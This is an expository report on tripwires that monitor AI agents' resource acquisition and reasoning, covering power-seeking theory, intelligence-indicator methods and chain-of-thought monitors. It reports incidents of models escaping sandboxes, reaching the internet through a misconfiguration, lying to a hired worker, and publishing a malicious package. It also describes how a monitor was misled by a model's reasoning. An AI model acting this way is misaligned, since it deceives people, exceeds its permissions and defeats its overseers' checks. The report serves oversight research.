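# Tripwires on AI Agents' Preparatory and Resource-Acquiring Actions

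## What a tripwire is and which actions count as preparation

In AI safety, a tripwire is a rule set in advance that links an observable event in an AI system's operation to a response, such as an alert to a human, a pause or a shutdown. This report concerns tripwires on agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a payment service. Before an agent can do something it should not, it usually has to get something else, such as a password, a faster computer or internet access. A preparatory action is a step that does no harm itself but makes a later action possible. It is also a resource acquisition if it gives the agent something it did not have at the start. Developers and researchers disagree about whether tripwires should fire on these steps or wait for stronger evidence of misbehavior, such as a bad aim in the agent's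 reasoning or a breach of what its operator permitted.

### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to software that treats certain passages of its output as instructions. These passages are called tool calls. In each one, the model uses an agreed format to name a tool and specify what the tool should do, such as run a command or fetch a page. The software carries out the call and returns the result to the model as new text, and the model then writes its next call. The whole sequence of actions in one run is called the trajectory. Each call passes through software that the developer controls, so the developer can record, delay or refuse it, and most tripwires on agents depend on this ability.

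Many models also write out their reasoning before they act or answer. A monitor can read this text, called the chain of thought, along with the tool calls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), an account of the company's safeguards, says that a model that writes that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves that intention out.

A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder use a system. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment where an agent can work without affecting anything outside it. At OpenAI, the sandbox itself limits the model's privileges, virtual machines separate the work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

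A tripwire detects an action and triggers a response, whereas a sandbox is meant to prevent the action. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models, and it now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

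### The parts of a tripwire

A tripwire needs an event to watch for, a threshold at which the event counts, and a response. OpenAI, for example, trains its frontier models without live internet access, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The event is an internet connection, the threshold is a single connection, and the response is to stop the work, regardless of why the model connected.

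Responses can also exist separately from triggers. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the same safeguards, describes a "Control Room" that halts further model output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order, which still has to come from a person or another rule. OpenAI built this control into the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research job doesn't need its own off switch.

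Changing any one part makes a different rule. If the operator raises the threshold from "any connection" to "any connection to an address outside an approved list", ordinary downloads go through. If the operator replaces the stop with an alert, a false alarm (a trigger on a run in which nothing was wrong) is much less disruptive, but the agent keeps working while somebody reads the message.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early and influential account of the idea in chapter 9 of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about controlling AI far more capable than people. He places tripwires among the methods that limit what an AI can do, as opposed to methods that shape what it wants. John Danaher's summary of the chapter for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, sets out three kinds:

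- Behavioural tripwires are detectors around a "boxed" AI, one that its developers have closed off from the world, and they pick up any attempt to breach the containment, for instance by radio.
- Ability tripwires are regular tests of skill. The project shuts the AI down if a new ability appears, if a skill improves unusually fast or if the AI comes close to some capability threshold.
- Content tripwires monitor the AI's internal processing for suspicious changes, such as a change in how it represents its final values.

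One of Bostrom's examples of a behavioural tripwire is a fake Ethernet port that looks like an internet connection and triggers a shutdown if the AI tries to use it. *Superintelligence 13*, Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on the book, classes such bait as "honey pots", which tempt an undesirable AI into an action that reveals it. The fake port is a tripwire on resource acquisition because it responds to the attempt to get network access, and nobody has to know why the AI wanted it. Bostrom counts an attempt to reach off-limits computing resources as behaviour, but he puts unexpected patterns in an AI's resource use under content.

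He thought tripwires were useful mainly during development and alongside other methods, because a sufficiently advanced AI might find a way to subvert them. He also expected trouble from impatient managers. If they switch the system back on after a token fix, the project has gained no safety, even if the tripwire worked as designed.

The alignment community's usual definition is narrower than the one given at the start. The *Tripwire* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, defines a tripwire as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment (roughly, aims or behaviour that diverge from what the developers intended) and automatically shuts the AI down. Under this definition, an event must be a sign of misalignment to count as a trigger. That is awkward for acquisitions, because people disagree about whether a request for a bigger computer is such a sign. It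 seems better to allow any observable event to be chosen as the trigger and to argue separately about what it means.

### Capability thresholds

In AI governance, "tripwire" can also refer to a model's capability rather than an agent's action. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, uses the term for a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. Such tripwires are part of if-then commitments, which require certain safeguards if a model has a certain capability. If those safeguards are not in place, the developer delays deployment or development.

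Karnofsky proposed six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyber operations, and the other two concern mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. He wanted each tripwire to connect to a plausible threat with very high damage potential, such as a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage to society. He also paired them with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run. In one such test, a model would guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task that is as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. One of his four domains is autonomy, which he describes as the ways in which models could create or accumulate significant resources without humans in the loop. Even there, the developer tests whether a model has the ability, and none of the six tripwires is triggered when a model actually accumulates resources.

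Developers' frameworks have changed since then. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the AI developer Anthropic's first policy defined capability levels with required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version effective from 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is organised around a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and "Risk Reports" with external review, and the notes on the old safety levels are in an appendix. Anthropic still uses thresholds and revised one of them in May. According to GovAI, frameworks of this type have also served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

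OpenAI still uses named levels. In September 2026 its *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra was the company's first to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November the company gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating and released it only to vetted customers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had reported in August that the framework behind these ratings was being rewritten. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that companies prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the proposal, the thresholds would rest largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts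 the continuation of a text, not how a particular agent behaves.

A capability threshold concerns what a model could do, and the response usually applies to the model as a whole, setting who may use it and with which safeguards. A tripwire instead detects an action that an agent took in one run, and the response applies to that run. OpenAI explains the Critical level as the ability, "with the right tools and access", to discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out attacks on them without a human directing the individual steps. This threshold assumes the model has the tools and access, while a tripwire on acquisition would fire when an agent obtains them.

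### What an agent can acquire

The resources that matter most here are compute (processing power and the machines that supply it), credentials, money, accounts and identities, network access and human help. *Superintelligence 8*, notes on an earlier chapter of Bostrom's book, already mentions hacking as a way to steal hardware, money and infrastructure, and social manipulation as a way to get support. An agent pursues such things as instrumental goals, meaning that they help with some other goal.

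The most usable definition of the worrying cases comes from *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a February report for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. The report borrows a method that US intelligence developed during the Cold War to anticipate threats such as missile launches. In this method, an "indicator" is a behaviour to watch for, and an "indication" is documented evidence that it has occurred. One of the report's seven indicators of a loss of control over AI is unauthorized resource acquisition, defined as "autonomous efforts to seek or obtain external resources beyond authorized boundaries". This includes accessing restricted tools, networks or APIs (interfaces through which one program uses another), acquiring higher system permissions, recruiting people through manipulation, and removing data to set up a lasting capability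 elsewhere. An AI that modifies its own internals falls under a different indicator.

IST lists four signals that an operator can use to detect such acquisition: anomalous API calls, unexpected network connections, unusual permission requests and attempts to exfiltrate data (move it out of the system). The first three are useful only to an operator who already knows what is normal for the task, and the fourth may be the harm itself rather than preparation for it. Similarly, the phrase "beyond authorized boundaries" in the definition applies only if somebody has already set the boundaries. But the words "seek or obtain" make the definition usefully broad, since they cover even a failed search for a password.

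Acquiring any resource on the list can be innocent or worrying. The first four rows below are invented examples. The last two draw on reported practice and real incidents, except for the innocent request for human help.

| Resource | An innocent instance | A worrying instance |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | An agent requests more memory because a job keeps crashing | An agent starts jobs on another team's servers and leaves them running after its task ends |
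| Credentials | An agent uses a key that its operator supplied for the task | An agent searches other people's files for a key |
| Money | An agent buys a train ticket within the user's budget | An agent moves funds into a balance that only it controls |
| Accounts and identities | An agent registers a dummy user to test a sign-up page | An agent opens an outside account under an invented name |
| Network access | An employee gives a model access to the internet for office work | A model in training gets past a network block |
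| Human help | An agent asks an engineer to explain some old code | A model hires a stranger to pass a check against machines, and lies about why |

IT之家 notes that OpenAI staff may give models access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. By contrast, Business Today reports that in September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet without permission by exploiting a misconfiguration in DNS, the service that translates site names into addresses.

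Before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, the research organisation Alignment Research Center tested the model on a task that involved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs off websites. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues retell it, the model hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model reasoned that it should not reveal the truth and claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle. IST connects the episode with deception, self-preservation and scheming but does not mention resource acquisition, although its own definition of resource acquisition includes recruiting people through manipulation. A tripwire on hiring people would have fired before the lie, and would have fired even if the model had told the truth.

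### The failing test

An invented example can help compare rules. An engineer tells an agent to fix a failing software test, which is a small program that checks whether another program gives the right result. The test keeps running out of memory, so the agent asks for a larger machine through the company's usual request form but gets no answer. The agent then searches the project's files for a cloud key, a credential that would let it rent machines from a cloud provider at the company's expense. It finds none, so it opens an account with another provider to run the test there.

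Nobody has been harmed so far, and the test may well pass within the hour. The agent has asked for compute, looked for a credential and obtained an account. An overeager assistant might do all this just to get the test to pass, but an agent might also do it to get a machine that nobody at the company can see or switch off. The tool calls up to this point might be identical in both cases, and the chain of thought might mention only the test. The engineer's instruction did not mention machines, keys or accounts, so it neither permitted nor forbade these steps. Which of them, if any, should trigger a rule?

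## The case for triggering on acquisition, whatever the stated goal

One answer is that a rule should fire when the agent starts searching for a cloud key, and again when it opens the outside account, whatever the machine is for. The strongest form of the argument is that agents with very different goals can all use the same few resources, so an agent that is going to do harm will probably try to get some of them first. Getting a resource also leaves a trace, such as a line in a log, while having a goal does not, so a rule on acquisitions can work even if nobody knows the agent's goal.

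Nearly all the published debate is about the first part, the shared resources. Most participants want to know whether advanced AI would take power away from humanity. A monitoring rule depends on a much weaker claim than that, so not all of their objections apply to it.

### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different goals call for the same means. Its best-known early statements are Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) and the work of Nick Bostrom. As Gallow summarizes their shared view in *Instrumental Divergence*, a philosophical critique, we should expect a system to want to survive, keep its desires as they are, improve itself and acquire resources, even if we know nothing about what it ultimately wants.

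Bostrom holds that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". From this he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. In an extreme example from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, an agent tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, turns the whole planet into computing equipment, because more compute helps even when the goal is pure mathematics.

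Triggering on acquisition is attractive because we could predict an agent's means without knowing its goals. Bostrom and Omohundro argued informally that this is possible, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a version of the claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

### Two doors

A small invented example shows the core of their result. An agent must choose between two doors and can't go back afterward. The left door leads to a single final outcome, A. The right door leads to a room where the agent can choose between three others, B, C and D. We don't know what the agent values, so we treat the value of each outcome as an independent random draw from the same continuous range. Each of the four is then equally likely to be the best, whatever the outcomes are, so an agent that always chooses the best option goes right with probability 3/4.

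Turner and colleagues reach this kind of conclusion by counting. Any four different values, say 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The 10 falls on A in six of these arrangements and on B, C or D in the other 18, so most arrangements favour the right door. The theorem guarantees only that, whichever values we start from, at least as many arrangements favour the side with more options as favour the other side. It does not guarantee a three-to-one majority.

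They also give a measure of power, which they understand as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. V\* is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a shut-down agent has a power of 1/2 because it is stuck with one random reward. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has a power of 2/3.

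The theorem depends on some strong conditions:

- The environment is a finite Markov decision process, a model with a limited number of states in which each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities.
- The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning that no other way of choosing actions would earn it more reward. For the result about final outcomes, it maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so nothing that happens on the way to the outcome matters.
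- The options have a certain symmetry. By swapping labels, we can match everything behind the smaller door with something behind the larger one.
- "Most" reward functions means most of the ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states, with every shuffle counting equally.

Shutdown fits the model well because it leads to only one outcome. In Turner and colleagues' example from the video game Pac-Man, a ghost kills the player if it goes left from one position, ending the game, while going elsewhere leaves thousands of possible futures open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

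The paper proves results about keeping options open, but it only conjectures, in its closing discussion, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. It also includes an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. Anyone who cites the theorem to support a tripwire on credentials or compute is therefore relying on the conjecture.

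Another problem is that the count depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines that the designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Similarly, if we split outcome A into ten versions that differ only in the colour of the wallpaper, the left door leads to ten of the thirteen outcomes. But an agent that doesn't care about wallpaper will go right exactly as often as before, because its behaviour depends on the values it actually has. Turner and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and so don't pick from the shuffles at random.

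### Useful things that nobody pursues

Gallow mainly objects to the inference in Bostrom's thesis from "this would be useful to have" to "the agent will probably go after it". Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many aims, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt might fail and would take time worth more than the money. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what the agent would have to give up, the risks and the alternatives. An agent whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources on the way, since this would delay the milk.

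Gallow then checks which tendencies remain if we draw an agent's desires at random. He uses a lenient standard, under which an action counts as convergent if the agent's probability of choosing it from n options is above 1/n. Gallow finds biases towards actions that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or allow more choices later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources. In a comment on an earlier draft, Gallow describes two opposing effects. Plans that seek power early are more numerous, because they branch into more later choices, but they also leave more to chance. Gallow has no idea which effect is stronger in a given case.

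So Gallow more or less agrees with Turner's group about options, but disagrees about resources, on which Turner's group had offered only a conjecture.

Thorstad makes a related point about agents with more than one value. Money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In the failing-test example, a rented machine would help the agent pass the test. Whether the agent opens an account to get one depends on how much trouble that is and on whether its training has given it values like Thorstad's.

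Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He measures power by the range of probabilities that an agent can bring about. If one option allows everything that another allows and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to choose the broader option. If that option widens the agent's range in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1, and will even run a small risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that extra money, energy or compute might have this effect, because these help with whatever the agent wants. This is probably the best theoretical support for watching acquisitions, though he warns that it involves "quite a bit of idealization".

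Real options rarely compare so neatly, since most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. His proof works for three or more outcomes. With four, he compares two options. One lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each.

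| What the agent values | Expected value if it rules one outcome out | Expected value if it raises one outcome's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please favors the option that protects against the one bad result, while one that is hard to please favors the option with a better chance of the one good result. Unless we know which kind of agent it is, we can't say which option gives it more power in a sense that predicts its choice.

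Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts the most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is attractive for almost any goal. It may predict relatively little about agents in a world like ours, where many parties hold power and pursuing it is risky. An agent trying to fix a software test today is in the second group.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

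None of these models describes a system that a company has trained. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that agents can observe only part of the situation in most real tasks and that even learned policies that outperform people are rarely optimal. They still expected their main conclusions to generalise.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli removed the requirement of optimality. Their result depends instead on whether someone can "retarget" the decision-maker, meaning that changing its settings would direct it towards different outcomes. This covers a wide range of decision procedures, including any that depend only on the expected value of outcomes. The paper also quantifies the earlier result about optimal policies. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the same theory to learned policies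 and predicts that they tend to seek power for most settings of the reward function, but only "insofar as" they optimise the reward function they were trained on. The theorem doesn't show how far today's agents do that, which is an empirical question.

Training can also produce acquisitive behaviour for reasons unrelated to optimality. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent learned to value collecting keys as well as opening chests, and when the researchers put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it gathered keys and ignored the chests. This was a bad strategy, since the keys were only useful for opening chests. Thorstad considers such errors much less likely in language models, which have learned from text about nearly everything. That may be right, but the example shows that an agent can over-acquire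 out of a habit from training, and we can't predict such behaviour from a theorem about rational agents or from a refutation of one.

### What a tripwire needs from the argument

Thorstad and Gallow argue against the conclusion that advanced AI would probably cause a catastrophe. Thorstad points out that this conclusion requires many agents to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. A tripwire relies on much weaker assumptions, namely that agents that are going to do harm usually acquire something first, and that harmless agents make the same kind of acquisition less often.

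Convergence gives some support to the first of these requirements, because if almost any goal benefits from credentials and compute, then harmful goals do too. But it counts against the second, because acquiring a resource reveals less about an agent's goal when the resource is useful for more goals. If harmful and harmless agents looked for a cloud key equally often, catching an agent looking for one would not change the odds that it is harmful.

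If most errands, like fetching milk in Gallow's example, give an agent no reason to collect resources, then an agent that collects them anyway is doing something its errand doesn't explain, and somebody should look into it. So a person who rejects instrumental convergence has more reason to react to an acquisition, even though they have less reason to expect one.

The objections still leave a reason to watch acquisitions. The tendency does not show that any particular acquisition is dangerous, because that depends on what the task required, which the theory does not cover. Nor does the theory predict how often agents take more than they need. Researchers have to measure that rate before anyone can work out how many false alarms a rule would cause.

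An alert, or a pause while the agent asks for permission, is fairly easy to justify on such weak evidence, but an automatic shutdown is not, unless no legitimate task could require the resource. OpenAI's automatic stop for training runs that reach the internet meets this condition because no training task there needs a connection. The same rule would repeatedly interrupt an agent that uses the internet for office work.

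### What leaves a trace

The claim about traces looks stronger than the claim about shared resources, at least for agents that act through tool calls. In the failing-test example, the request for a larger machine is on the company's form, the search for a key is in the command log, and the new account is visible in the network traffic. An acquisition also tends to involve another party. Here, the outside provider has its own record of the account, regardless of what the agent later writes about it.

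Goals are harder to observe. Thorstad, though sceptical of the wider argument, accepts that misaligned goals may be hard to detect. Advanced systems are complex and difficult to interpret, and a system whose goals its developers would reject may have an incentive to hide them. Thorstad still gives some weight to models' answers. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, and its moral reasons were sensible. Thorstad treats this as evidence that language models understand that nobody wants a goal pursued at all costs.

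A defender of acquisition triggers would reply that this is a stated goal, and that a model can easily state any goal. But it has to obtain a machine before it can run a job on it, and the action it takes to obtain the machine is the same whether or not it describes that action honestly.

Lying about a goal seems easier for an agent than hiding an acquisition. The lie takes one sentence, while getting hold of a server without leaving any record takes skill and usually some luck. Still, some acquisitions are hard to spot. A search for a credential may look like ordinary file reading, and an agent can disguise an acquisition, for instance by spreading it over many small requests. Goals can also leave some evidence in the agent's chain of thought, though that evidence is unreliable.

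### Indications and warning

Military analysts worked from the same reasoning for decades. They couldn't read an enemy's intentions, so they watched its preparations for signs of an attack. *The Origins of Indications Intelligence* reports that early in the Korean War, a Canadian intelligence committee wanted a system for tracking specific signs that war might be imminent, and that the Americans already had an advanced one.

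*The Monitoring of War Indicators* (Patton, 1959), published in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*, describes the American system for detecting in advance any Soviet intent to start hostilities by inferring it from Soviet preparations. *Watchman for All Seasons*, another article from the agency, explains that analysts needed this indirect method because they were unlikely to have direct access to policy-making circles in Moscow or Peking. So they asked how many submarines were outside their usual waters, or whether anyone was crating up art treasures and moving them out of the capital.

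Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrowed this method for AI, but Patton defines an indicator more strictly than they do, as a major action that the Soviets "must take before they are ready for hostilities". An indication is again the evidence that it is happening. For an agent, "searches for credentials outside the project's files" could be an indicator, and a log entry showing the agent opening a colleague's key file would be an indication. The list of indicators helps a reviewer pick out that entry from thousands of others.

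The lists grouped actions by how close they seemed to war, from long-range preparations that committed the enemy to nothing to moves so urgent and costly that they implied a decision to fight. Warnings also rose in steps. The first might convey only unease, a later one that hostilities might be imminent if certain further actions followed, and the last a conviction that an attack was coming. Patton looked for patterns rather than a single decisive sign. This could work for agents as well, with a note in the log when the agent asks for a larger machine, an alert when it searches for a key, and a pause when it opens an account in another name.

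In *A Study in Indications Methodology*, Ramsey and Boerner tested how well patterns of indicators could separate one explanation from another. They took 28 of the 123 indicators listed by the National Indications Center, which ran the American system, and seven hypotheses about what the Soviet bloc might be doing, such as a surprise attack, a limited war or a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. Five experienced judges scored how strongly each indicator counted for or against each hypothesis, on a scale from −2 to +2. When eight of the indicators were analysed more closely, surprise attack, pre-emptive attack and escalation to general war had distinctive patterns, but limited war and guerrilla war looked very similar. Some indicators were ambiguous on their own. New cipher systems, for example, could be protection for a surprise attack, but they could also be explained in several other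 ways. An indicator that fits two hypotheses equally well can't help to choose between them, and the cloud key has this problem. Because the scores were the judges' opinions, the study shows that experts could tell the patterns apart on paper but doesn't show that the patterns predicted real wars.

Patton acknowledged a weakness of the method. In a local crisis, preparation for a limited attack "may be as complete as it will ever be" even though political leaders have not decided to attack and may never do so. Watchers can see that the troops are ready, but not whether anyone will give the order. Similarly, when an agent already holds a working cloud key, the tripwire has fired and every later action is possible, but the acquisition doesn't show whether a harmful one will follow.

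He also wanted analysts to treat every military exercise as a possible rehearsal for an attack, which makes false alarms more likely. He thought joint review by several agencies kept these under control. Grabo's later monograph, *Warning Intelligence*, still lists the "cry-wolf syndrome" and enemy deception among the hazards of the work.

Patton's indicators were steps the enemy had to take, so their absence was informative. An agent, however, doesn't always need to acquire resources. If an operator has already given it internet access, credentials and a code repository for its ordinary work, it may be able to do serious harm without acquiring anything new, and a tripwire on acquisitions would not trigger.

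## The case for triggering on goals and reasoning

A tripwire that triggers only on what an agent acquires doesn't account for why the agent acted, and the same command can be routine or alarming depending on the reason.

Suppose the agent in the failing-test example writes, just before searching the project's files, "This machine is too small for the test, so I'll see if the project has a cloud key." In another run it writes, "A machine outside the company would keep running after they stop this one." The next command is the same in both runs, so an acquisition rule has to treat them alike. A person who read both sentences would let the first run continue, perhaps with a reminder about credentials, and stop the second at once. The second sentence would be alarming even if the engineer had supplied the key.

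*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the main published case for monitoring a model's written reasoning. Its authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, and Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed it. The paper reports that models that cheat, manipulate data or obey instructions planted in a web page often say so plainly in their reasoning, as in "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A chain of thought can also reveal an unwelcome goal before the model acts on it. The paper recommends this monitoring alongside other safety methods, and almost nobody in this debate wants to stop monitoring actions. They disagree about how much weight to give the written reasoning.

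### How a reasoning monitor works

The monitor is usually a second language model. It reads the agent's task and chain of thought, often with the tool calls and their results, looks for certain kinds of misbehaviour, and returns a suspicion score, for example between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the tripwire fires, and the system can block the action, replace it with a safer one or send the run for closer review. In the failing-test example, the sentence about memory might score 0.1 and the sentence about outliving a shutdown 0.9.

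One way to choose the threshold is to score runs known to be honest. *A False Average* (2026), a study of monitors on agents that sometimes cheat at their tasks, did this separately for each of three agents and flagged any run that reached the 95th percentile of that agent's honest scores. This should flag about 5% of honest runs, but it flagged 8% for two of the agents and 26% for the third, because the honest scores were bunched between 0.0 and 0.1 and many runs tied at the threshold.

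Companies add further stages. Anthropic's offline monitor uses a prompted Claude model to read transcripts after the fact, then applies a second filter. OpenAI's production system assigns a priority to each problem it detects and pages the security team for those with the highest priority.

### Why a model would write its reasons down

Korbak and colleagues give two explanations, which they call necessity and propensity. Necessity comes from the design of the Transformer, which nearly all leading models use. As a Transformer works out its next word, information passes in one direction through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it out as text and reads it in again. A long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last therefore has to go through the chain of thought at some point. Propensity comes from training.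 Models learn from human text first, so by default they use words in the chain of thought much as people do.

Propensity is a model's habit of thinking out loud even when it doesn't need to, as it may on an easy task. Different training could weaken this habit.

This distinction matters a great deal for tripwires on acquisition, because many single acquisitions seem to need little reasoning. A plan to copy a model out of a company's systems unnoticed probably needs a lot of reasoning, but searching a folder for a password takes one command. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, especially once people trust AI systems with high-stakes work. When an acquisition needs little reasoning, a monitor that looks for the reason behind it relies mostly on the model's habit of explaining itself.

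### What the reasoning adds to the actions

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) directly compares monitors, using tests introduced in "Monitoring Monitorability" (Guan et al., 2025). Astra does a task, and the monitor, another model called GPT-5.6 Sol, answers a question about what Astra did. In some tests, the task includes a planted hint, and Sol judges whether it influenced Astra's answer. In others, Sol identifies which steps Astra took on a problem with few valid solutions, or judges whether Astra tried to cheat on a coding task. One version of the monitor sees only the chain of thought, one sees only the actions and outputs, and one sees everything.

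OpenAI scores the monitors with a measure called g-mean². In its basic form, this is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of clean cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags every run scores 0 because it clears nothing. Averaged over the tests, both monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than the one that saw only actions. Scores generally rose as the chains of thought got longer.

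*A False Average*, by contrast, reports that a monitor that read only the agents' actions, with all reasoning removed, caught 126 of 127 cheating runs (37 of 38, 68 of 68 and 21 of 21 for the three agents), so the reasoning could add almost nothing. With a stricter threshold, a suspicion score of 0.5 that no honest run reached, the action-only monitor missed 16 cheating runs. In 13 of these, the agent's narration was still suspicious enough to reach the lower, calibrated threshold.

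These results are compatible because cheating in *A False Average* nearly always showed in the commands, whereas a planted hint can change an answer without changing any command. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that monitoring actions alone did much worse than monitoring with reasoning. In several examples from its hint tests, the final answer did not mention the hint, although the reasoning linked it to the answer.

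*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that access to an agent's reasoning helped monitors when the agent revealed a hidden side task there but showed no sign of it in its tool calls. The researchers still monitored only actions in their main experiments, because the reasoning may be unavailable or unfaithful.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction. It considers many highly destructive actions incriminating enough on their own, but says actions can't show whether a model that did badly on a test was trying to fail. When OpenAI told models to covertly sabotage its systems in a test environment, monitors with access to the actions did significantly better than monitors with access only to the reasoning.

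An acquisition is somewhere in between. A monitor can find the search for a cloud key in the command log, so the chain of thought could only help to explain the search.

### A model that called its own plan an attack

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a run in which the model's written reasons mattered a great deal. Claude Mythos 5 was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, a test in which a model has to break into a fictional company's systems and find hidden information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, so that the fictional company would install it.

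Before doing so, the model considered whether the repository was real. It reasoned that, if so, going ahead would mean attacking real systems, which it called "NOT okay". It then decided that the setting was staged. It didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates, which were genuine, and it took the 2026 date on the systems as proof of a simulation. It went ahead, and 15 outside systems installed the package.

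A trigger on the model's own description of its plan would have fired at that sentence, about 1,300 actions before the package went live. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (August 2026) stresses that the model kept pursuing its goal after its own reasoning had flagged a problem. On this reading, the case is a good argument for monitoring chains of thought.

Anthropic then replayed the transcript through its offline monitor, which is meant mainly to detect catastrophic sabotage but should also catch unusually reckless behaviour. In a September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic reports that the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation had led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results,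 the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

So the reasoning contained both the best warning in the transcript and the argument that led the monitor to dismiss it. To catch this run, a monitor would have had to check the claim that this was a simulation. The tool results provided evidence for doing so. When Anthropic showed them one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions.

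The monitor also needed to check whether the model's belief that it was in a simulation changed what it did. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the plan, with added evidence that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns, as before. If the model would have carried on either way, its belief in a simulation does little to excuse its actions. It did abandon the original route when a line in the output explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet.

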